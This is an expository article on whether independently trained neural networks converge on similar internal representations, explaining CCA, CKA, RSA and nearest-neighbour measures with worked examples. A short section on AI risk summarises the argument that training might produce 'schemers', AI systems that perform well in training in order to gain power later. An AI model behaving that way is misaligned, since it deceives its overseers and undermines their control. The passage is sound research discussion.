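# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks, and its limits

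## What it means for two networks to represent things alike

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to develop similar internal descriptions of the same inputs. Researchers have looked for it since the mid-2010s, at first mostly in networks that classify images, and have often found similar but not identical descriptions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT (2024) made a bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Phillip Isola, the senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the field finds this obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The disagreement is partly about the experiments and partly about what "similar"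 should mean.

### Layers, activations and training runs

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The second layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on until the last layer produces an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The list of all the activations in one layer is a vector, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Within a single language model, distances between these vectors tend to reflect meaning. In Quanta Magazine's example, the vector for "dog" lies close to those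 for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

The weights start as random numbers. Training feeds the network batches of examples and, after each batch, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This is called stochastic gradient descent. The seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds still reach nearly the same performance, and their error often falls along nearly the same curve. In *Git Re-Basin*, a study of how to merge separately trained networks, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) treated this regularity as something that needed explaining.

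Large models are first pretrained on raw data, learning to predict missing pieces of it, such as the next word of a text, so developers don't have to label examples by hand. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, treat this as a defining feature of the "foundation models" that most current systems are built on. Fine-tuning then continues the training on narrower material, for example to make the model follow instructions. It is part of post-training, which has supplied a growing share of recent gains in capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

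The stages of training matter for any claim of convergence because only networks that start from different weights can converge. Two chat assistants fine-tuned from one pretrained model started from the same weights, so a similarity between them may be inherited. A shared origin also affects the weights themselves. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that averaging two networks' weights works most readily when both had the same starting point and the same early training.

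To compare two networks, a researcher picks one layer in each and feeds both the same n inputs. Network A's responses form an activation matrix X, with one row for each input and one column for each of the layer's d neurons. Network B's form a matrix Y, which also has n rows but may have a different number of columns. Row 17 of X is A's representation of the seventeenth input, and column 5 contains the fifth neuron's responses to all the inputs. When one network is a vision model and the other a language model, a picture and its caption can count as the same input. The rows of X and Y correspond because both networks received the same inputs in the same order, but the columns do not, and most of the difficulty in the field comes from this mismatch. A comparison also holds only for the inputs used, so two networks that agree on ordinary photographs may disagree on unusual ones.

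### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

A toy network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is three times the first activation plus the second. For the input (5, 2), the activations are (3, 0) and the output is 9. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. Its activations for the same input are (0, 3), and its output is also 9. The two networks give the same output for every input, but comparing their first neurons would make them look like opposites, because one is silent whenever the other is active.

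Reordering the neurons in any hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, provided the weights and biases are reordered to match. The layer's activations are h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W holds the incoming weights, b holds the biases and σ is the nonlinear function. The next layer multiplies h by a weight matrix V. To reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix P, we replace W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before σ gives the same result as reordering after it, so the next layer receives VPᵀPσ(Wx + b). Since PᵀP is the identity, this equals Vσ(Wx + b), which is what it received before.

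A layer of d neurons can be ordered in d! ways (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and the number of orderings for a whole network is the product of these counts over its hidden layers. For a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The random seed alone determines which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches.

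Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, confirmed earlier findings that the neurons of networks with different seeds are not simply reorderings of one another. Finding the best matching of neurons is therefore not enough to account for the differences between two networks.

### Which differences to ignore

Any measure of similarity depends on a choice about which differences to ignore. A change that doesn't affect a measure's score is called an invariance of that measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of existing measures, lists the invariances of each one. They can be roughly ordered from strict to permissive.

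Three measures are common in this literature. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of neurons in two networks that correlate most. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' tables of similarities between every pair of inputs. Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

| Change | Effect on X | What survives | A measure that ignores it |
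|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | X becomes XP, with P a permutation | Distances and angles between inputs | Soft matching distance, which pairs up neurons |
| Rotation or reflection | X becomes XQ, with QᵀQ the identity | Distances and angles | Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which turns one set of vectors to fit the other |
| Uniform scaling | X becomes aX, with a > 0 | Angles and relative distances | CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, which also ignore rotation |
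| Any invertible linear map | X becomes XA | Whatever a linear reader can extract | CCA, which ignores all of the above |

Rotation makes each new neuron a blend of the old ones, and reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it doesn't flatten any completely. Many measures also ignore a constant shift of all the vectors, usually by first subtracting each neuron's average.

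There is a good argument that a similarity measure should be invariant to any invertible linear transformation of a representation X, because the next layer can cancel the transformation. That layer begins by multiplying X by its weights W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives XAA⁻¹W = XW, so nothing downstream changes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept the algebra in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* but reject the conclusion for two reasons.

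One objection to a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps is that it can lose all power to discriminate. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no input's activation vector is a linear combination of the others, then some invertible map carries its activation matrix X exactly onto any other such matrix Y of the same size. The measure must therefore give every such pair the same score, however the networks were produced. This can happen with 1,000 photographs and a layer of 2,000 neurons. Another objection is that training is sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and networks with different seeds tend to share those directions. A measure that ignores stretching can't distinguish two networks that agree on these dominant directions from two that agree only on the directions with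 the least variation.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, as centered kernel alignment (CKA) does. Rotating a representation preserves every distance between inputs, and when the random starting weights favour no direction, training is no more likely to produce one rotated version than another.

Ignoring rotations, as CKA does, is a reasonable convention, but it does not match the changes a real network can undergo without altering its function. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which linear maps, applied before a given nonlinearity, can be undone by a linear map after it. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each one. Only a layer with no nonlinearity allows every invertible map. They also transformed the values entering one layer's ReLU in a small image classifier, froze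 the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did, since after a rotation ReLU sets different quantities to zero and no later linear layer can repair that for every input. So CKA ignores rotations that a ReLU network cannot compensate for, while its score changes when single neurons are rescaled, which the network can compensate for exactly.

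Trying to fix this by also ignoring single-neuron rescaling brings back the problem with wide layers. Any invertible linear map can be broken down into a rotation, a separate scaling of each axis and another rotation, so a measure unaffected by rotation or single-neuron rescaling is unaffected by every invertible linear map.

Some function-preserving changes are not on the ladder. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them for networks with one hidden layer. One can split a neuron into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, or add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Both edits leave every output the same but change the activation matrix, and therefore the similarities between inputs that CKA uses. Networks with more neurons than their task requires have the most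 room for such changes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe, by contrast, examines one network at a time. Researchers train this small classifier on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a picture contains a lion. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Training updates only the probe's weights, so the measurement does not change the network.

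Alain and Bengio placed probes along the depth of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and trained each to identify the object in the picture. The error fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error falls because later layers arrange the information in a form that the probes can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the danger only from the photograph.

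A probe's success needs careful interpretation because probes can succeed even on an untrained network. In a small digit classifier with random weights, the probes' error dropped from 8 per cent to 2 per cent after the first few layers.

### Information, arrangement and use

Claims that two networks "represent things alike" often conflate three questions: whether the networks encode the same information, whether they organize it similarly, and whether they use it similarly.

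*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X as informationally equivalent when I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0. This means that someone who knows either representation learns nothing more about the input from the other. The definition does not depend on format, so a photograph and a reversibly scrambled copy of it are informationally equivalent.

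Arrangement concerns how easily a limited decoder can extract the information, and which inputs lie near each other. Almudévar and Ortega make the limit explicit by fixing a family of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones, and measuring only the information that some decoder in the family can extract. Two representations may then differ under a weak family but match under a stronger one. Almudévar and Ortega argue that choosing a measure's invariances, the changes it ignores, also amounts to making an assumption about the decoder. CCA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap all measure arrangement, each with its own assumption.

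Use concerns what the rest of the network does with a representation. Changing the toy network's output weights from 3 and 1 to −3 and −1 reverses the sign of its output but leaves its hidden activations identical for every input, so every measure in the table still shows a perfect match. The original and changed networks differ in their readout, the part that turns a representation into an output. Inferring from outputs to representations is more reliable. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step alone accounts for the gap.

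A probe can show that a network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that the network's later computations use, and gathers cases where the two differ. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task never required. Researchers can decode an object's category from many regions of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how a person will categorise it. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to remove or alter that information inside the network and check whether behaviour changes as expected.

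### The connection to AI risk

Whether networks converge matters to the dispute over whether advanced AI systems might only pretend to share their designers' aims. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, and gives a counting argument for expecting one. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within each episode. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the coins, something that tracks them closely, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to perform well now and gain power for later. Many more goals therefore produce good training behaviour with scheming than without it, so, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument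 treats training as a draw from a large pool of possible networks that all score well. Evidence that separate runs produce the same internals seems to weaken it, because training would then reach only a small part of that pool, whereas evidence that they produce different internals seems to support it.

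## How CCA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are computed

Researchers usually judge whether separate training runs produce the same internal representations by computing a single similarity score. Different formulas for this score can disagree completely about the same pair of networks, because each ignores different changes to the activations. An example small enough to work by hand shows where they disagree.

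Take four photographs: a dog by day, a dog at night, a car by day and a car at night. The feature f₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) separates dogs from cars, and f₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1) separates day from night. Four networks, each with two neurons in the layer of interest, respond like this:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
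| Dog at night | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| Car by day | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| Car at night | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) |

Network A has one neuron per feature. Network B is A rotated by 45 degrees, so each of its neurons mixes the two features. Network C is A with the dog-or-car neuron responding ten times as strongly, or (10f₁, f₂), and network D is A with the day-or-night neuron scaled up in the same way, or (f₁, 10f₂). CCA and CKA both begin by subtracting each neuron's mean, but every neuron here already averages zero over the four photographs, so that step can be skipped.

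### Canonical correlation analysis

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936 to relate two sets of measurements. Applied to two networks, it finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. CCA then finds the next best pair, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The output is a list of canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, all between 0 and 1.

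Three matrix operations give the whole list:

1. Whiten each layer, which means replacing X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). The columns of Q_X are uncorrelated and have length 1, but their weighted sums are the same ones that X's columns can form. Do the same for Y.
2. Multiply the results to get Q_XᵀQ_Y.
3. Find the singular values of this product, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. These are the canonical correlations.

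Klabunde and colleagues list two standard ways to combine the ρᵢ into a single score, their mean and the mean of their squares.

CCA's invariance comes from the whitening step. In network A, f₁ has length 2, so whitening turns it into f₁/2. In network C, 10f₁ has length 20, so whitening also gives f₁/2. Networks A, C and D therefore have identical whitened matrices, the product in step 2 is the identity, and both canonical correlations are 1. For A and B the product is a rotation matrix, whose singular values are also both 1. CCA treats two layers as the same whenever a linear readout could extract the same quantities from each, regardless of how strongly each layer represents them.

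### SVCCA and PWCCA

A trained layer usually has many directions in which its activations barely vary, and whitening stretches these until they count as much as the rest. To avoid this, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first found each layer's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by how much variance each carries. They kept the top components that together explain 99 per cent of the variance and discarded the rest, which they judged to be mostly noise. Then they ran CCA on what remained and averaged the correlations.

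Their example compares a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain it exactly. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one wide layer and useful information in the other. Plain CCA returns the same correlations for both, fifty 1s followed by zeros. Removing low-variance directions before running CCA distinguishes the two cases, provided the noise is small.

Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different random seeds and found the directions on which a 512-neuron layer agreed best across the two. When they projected the layer's output onto the top 25 directions, the classifier kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining. Keeping random or highly active neurons instead required far more of them to match that accuracy. They also compared each layer during training with its own final state and found that layers near the input settle first, with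 the very top layers as an exception.

Because of the threshold, SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the same directions above the threshold. In network C, f₁ carries 100/101 of the variance, just over 99 per cent, so SVCCA discards f₂. In network D it discards f₁. The remaining directions have nothing in common, so SVCCA gives the two networks a score of 0, although plain CCA gives them 1.

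Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the truncation with a weighted mean of the canonical correlations. They found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that stabilised earliest remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least stable ones kept changing. An unweighted mean gives both groups equal weight and so understates the similarity that matters for the task.

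Morcos and colleagues' projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations, Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ measures how much of the original layer the i-th canonical direction accounts for. It is proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ lists the values of that direction over the inputs and zⱼ lists those of the layer's j-th neuron, and the weights sum to 1. The researchers tested PWCCA on artificial layers of 200 neurons in which a known number of dimensions held a shared signal and the rest held noise. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the unweighted mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less and PWCCA stayed nearly constant.

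PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two networks, so swapping X and Y can change the score, as can rotating that network's neurons. Kornblith and colleagues showed that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. Squaring the correlations and the dot products inside the weights gives exactly the share of X's variance that the best linear prediction from Y explains.

### Centered kernel alignment

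Kornblith and colleagues took centered kernel alignment (CKA) from earlier work on kernel methods in machine learning. It compares relations between inputs, which removes the need to match neurons at all. The kernel K = XXᵀ is an n-by-n table, and its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors. The entry is positive when the two vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite ones. Network Y has its own table, L = YYᵀ. With both networks' activations centred, CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, adds up the products and normalises:

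CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Lu and colleagues describe the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as a long list of numbers. The score equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

The sum in the numerator also equals ‖XᵀY‖², which leads to the usual formula for linear CKA:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

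With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons, this version needs tables of 512 by 512 where the first needs 10,000 by 10,000.

For networks A and C, XᵀY has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 1,600 + 16 = 1,616. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, with norm √32 ≈ 5.66, and YᵀY has 400 and 4, with norm about 400.02. The CKA score is 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02) ≈ 0.71. For A and B, the numerator is 32 and each norm is √32, so the score is 1.

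The kernels of networks A and C show why their CKA score is below 1. In A, the dot products of the dog by day with itself, the dog at night, the car by day and the car at night are 2, 0, 0 and −2. In C, they are 101, 99, −99 and −101. Network A therefore represents the two dog photographs as unrelated, while C represents them as almost the same.

CKA ignores rotations because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation matrix Q, and it ignores uniform scaling because the factor cancels in the ratio. It does change when a single direction is stretched. Kornblith and colleagues show how this differs from CCA by writing each score as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each network. CCA adds the squared overlap between the two components in each pair, while CKA first multiplies it by the variance of both components, so a shared direction counts in proportion to its variance in each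 layer. If the factor of 10 in network C grew without limit, CKA between A and C would fall only to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, because C would then have one effective feature where A has two, and that feature is still shared. CKA between C and D is 0.02 because their dominant features differ.

The dot product is one of many possible kernels. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), which shrinks quickly towards zero with distance and so puts more weight on close pairs. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

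### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had already been comparing inputs instead of neurons for some years, because nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), takes the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces in a brain region and builds a representational dissimilarity matrix from these patterns. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines this matrix as a square table with one row and one column per stimulus, zeros on the diagonal, and the dissimilarity of two activity patterns in every other cell. RSA then correlates two such matrices. According to the review *Representational geometry*, this works equally well between two people, two species, or a brain region and a computer model.

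RSA's invariances depend on the choice of dissimilarity. With straight-line distance, RSA is unaffected by rotations and shifts, and correlating the distances makes it unaffected by uniform scaling too. Networks A and B have identical distances, so they score 1. In A, the six distances between photographs are 2 along the sides of a square and 2.83 along its diagonals. In C, they are 2 between photographs of the same object and about 20 between photographs of different objects. Correlating A's distances with C's gives 0.50, and correlating only their rank order gives 0.87.

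RSA and CKA are closely related. Squaring the distances in an RSA table, subtracting each row's and each column's mean, and adding back the overall mean gives −2 times the centred kernel, so the cosine between two such tables is exactly their CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this link to apply statistical results for one method to the other. The gap between 0.50 and 0.71 for networks A and C thus comes from how each method centres and squares the distances.

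### Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap

Huh and colleagues first used CKA to look for convergence among large models, and found only a weak trend even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict because it requires models to match on the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They instead used a measure based only on each input's nearest neighbours.

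For input i, let S_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in network A, excluding i, and let S_B(i) be the same for network B. The input's score is the number of neighbours the two sets share, divided by k, and the overall score is the average over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10. They used 1,000 images to compare vision models, and 1,024 images with captions to compare vision models with language models, so that an image's neighbours in one model could be compared with its caption's neighbours in the other. The score shares the name "mutual nearest neighbours" with an older technique, which pairs points across two sets that are already in the same space. The overlap score doesn't use distances between points in different networks.

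Rotation, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps the same k inputs closest leave every neighbour set unchanged. In the example with k = 2, the neighbours of the dog by day are the dog at night and the car by day in all four networks. The other photographs also keep the same neighbours, so every pair of networks scores 1. With k = 1, however, the dog by day is nearest to the dog at night in network C and to the car by day in network D, and the overlap between C and D falls to 0.

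Four photographs are also far too few for this measure, because unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. That average is two thirds in the example but only about 0.01 with 10 neighbours among 1,000 images.

Huh and colleagues relate CKA to the overlap score through an intermediate measure, which computes CKA's sum only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. Increasing k, the number of neighbours considered for each input, until it covers all the inputs gives CKA. Counting every near pair equally, whatever its dot product, gives the overlap score.

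| Measure | A and B | A and C | C and D | What it counts as the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same quantities are available to a linear reader |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 1 | 0 | The same quantities, among those that vary most |
| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same quantities, weighted by their share of one layer |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | 0.02 | The same pattern of dot products between inputs |
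| RSA (distance, linear correlation) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.49 | The same pattern of distances between inputs |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | The same closest inputs |

### The argument over wide layers

All the answers in the table are correct. Networks A and C hold the same two features but arrange the photographs differently. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA for wide layers because some invertible map carries any activation matrix onto any other in such layers. They show this with a short construction of the map.

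Suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows and p columns. Adding p − n suitable rows below each gives square invertible matrices X′ and Y′. Let A = (X′)⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation are XA = Y. If a measure s is unchanged by invertible linear maps, then s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third representation Z, even if X holds random numbers.

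Centring makes CCA fail with one fewer neuron. With four photographs, at most three centred columns can be independent, so any two layers with three neurons that are independent after centring would span the same space and score 1. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training images, so a meaningful CCA score for such a layer would need more inputs than the network was trained on.

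Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test that any similarity measure should pass. If two networks differ only in their random seeds, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. They trained ten image classifiers, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often each measure picked the right layer. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. They repeated the test on ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. For these they took activations at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest results.

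| Measure | Image classifiers (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
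| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 of the median | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

For image classifiers, CKA found the right layer almost every time, while the CCA family did little or no better than guessing. Changing SVCCA's variance threshold did not help. This was important because earlier studies had reported little similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds, and some of that dissimilarity evidently came from the measures.

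The measures performed much more similarly on Transformers, though these results are quoted less often. Every measure did far better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Kornblith and colleagues compared the Transformers on 75,804 words and word fragments, many more than any layer has neurons, so the saturation problem did not arise. The test also treats layers in the same position as ones that should match, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture but is still an assumption about what similarity means.

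### What the measures first showed

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that generalise end up more alike than networks that memorise. They trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five on the same images with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five, so the second group could succeed only by memorising. In early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another, though still well short of identical, while the memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels.

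Morcos and colleagues also varied width, training groups of five networks with layers from a quarter to seven times the standard size. Wider networks were more alike. Across these networks the correlation between CCA distance and accuracy on new images was −0.96, which led them to suggest that similarity between networks trained from different seeds might predict accuracy without test data. But width could explain much of this correlation, since the wider networks were also more accurate. In a third experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but various learning rates fell into five clusters that matched the learning rates, although all 200 had reached similar training error.

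Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the width finding with CKA and added that similarity levels off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the early layers were similar across the two datasets but the later ones were not. Untrained networks resembled the trained ones much less, so architecture alone did not account for the agreement. Much of the agreement between networks trained from different seeds was confined to a few dominant directions. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the two networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class.

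Most of this work concerned image classifiers. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared many more networks, all of them recurrent, meaning that they process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. The study trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, covering four architectures, two nonlinear functions, three sizes and 30 seeds per configuration. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and by nonlinear function, and CKA gave similar groups. But the networks' fixed points, the states in which a network stays when its input stops changing, looked nearly the same across architectures. In one task, the networks had to remember the latest value of each of three on-off signals. They typically had eight stable states, one for each combination of signals,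 with unstable states in between through which the network moves from one stable state to another. The networks therefore shared a mechanism, even though the geometry of their representations differed.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, studied width again, along with depth. They trained ResNets, image classifiers with shortcut connections that carry activations past some layers, with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width, using ten seeds for each configuration. Keeping every activation from such large networks in memory is impractical, so they computed CKA's numerator and denominator on batches of 256 images and averaged each across batches before dividing. Their estimator leaves out each image's similarity to itself, because including it would make the score depend on the batch size.

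They compared every layer with every other layer of the same network and found that large networks contain a long run of consecutive layers with almost identical representations, which they called the block structure. It depends on a network's size relative to its training data, and narrower networks also developed blocks when trained on less data. Within a block, a single principal component carries most of the variance and is preserved from layer to layer, and removing it almost erases the block from the comparison. Deleting layers from the middle of such a network hardly changed its accuracy.

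Across seeds, layers outside the block were reasonably similar, even between wide and deep networks when compared at the same proportion of total depth. Layers inside the block were highly dissimilar from one seed to the next. This limits the earlier finding that wider networks are more alike, because a network that is large enough relative to its data develops layers specific to each run. It is harder to say how much the contents of those layers differ, because two blocks with different dominant components, like networks C and D, would get a CKA near zero even if they agreed on everything else.

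The outputs also differed. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 wide networks with 100 deep ones of equal average accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the two groups differed in which images they misclassified by more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, wide networks were better at classifying scenes and deep networks were better at classifying consumer goods, by about 0.3 percentage points in each case.

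### Later measurements

Later studies, several of which Lu and colleagues list, changed what the compared networks have in common. Grigg and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained with and without labels have very similar middle layers but different final ones. Another 2021 study compared convolutional networks with Transformers that process images and found the opposite pattern, with different early layers and similar later ones. Huh and colleagues then compared 78 existing vision models, rather than networks trained for a single experiment. They also compared vision models with language models, all of them Transformers but trained on different types of data. Gröger and colleagues have since recalculated such comparisons against a chance baseline and found that agreement about neighbours holds up much better than agreement in CKA.

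Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased when a study samples both its inputs and its neurons, as every brain recording does. For such data they recommend the centered kernel distance, which measures the distance between two centred kernels, whereas CKA measures the angle between them. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator, whose variance they bound in terms of the number of inputs and neurons sampled, and the rate does not worsen for more complex images or sounds. The distance also depends on overall scale, so it is nonzero for two networks that differ only in scale, even though they have a CKA of 1.

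## How similarity scores mislead

A similarity score can be calculated correctly and still mislead about how similar two networks are. A few strong directions or unusual inputs can almost entirely determine it. The score can change when a network's behaviour doesn't, and vice versa. It also tends to rise with the width of the layers and the number of layers a researcher searches, even for networks with nothing in common. Researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems, but no single fix solves them all.

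### Strong directions hide weak ones

Networks C and D in the worked example scored 0.02 on CKA although they held the same two features. It is just as easy to produce a high score for two networks that do not hold the same two features. A third feature, f₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1), is positive for the dog by day and the car at night, and negative for the other two photographs. It is uncorrelated with both f₁ (dog or car) and f₂ (day or night). We can compare network C, which responds with (10f₁, f₂), with a new network, E, which responds with (10f₁, f₃).

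Both networks separate dogs from cars strongly, but their second neurons are unrelated. This difference would matter for any later layer that depended on the time of day, because a linear classifier can label all four photographs correctly as day or night from C's activations but not from E's.

For this pair, XᵀY has 400 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA's numerator is 160,000. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 400 and 4 on the diagonal, so the denominator is 160,016 and the score is 0.9999. RSA with straight-line distances also gives more than 0.9999. CCA's two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5, the only one of these scores that shows the difference.

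This happens even when the strong neuron is less than ten times as strong as the weak one. If it responds a times as strongly, CKA for this pair is a⁴/(a⁴ + 1), which is already 0.94 when a is 2. The fourth power appears because CKA weights each shared direction by the product of its variances in the two networks, and the strong neuron's variance in each network is proportional to a².

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much this matters in a real network. They took the last layer of BERT, an early Transformer language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained linear probes on the reduced layers to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. The probe was right 80 per cent of the time on the full layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.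 For each similarity measure, they counted how many components they had to delete before the difference between the reduced and original layers exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT with different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the difference exceeded the seed baseline | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
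| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect a difference until the probe on the layer had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA did better here but failed another test, in which it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Under CKA, the seventh layers were more alike than layers three steps apart.

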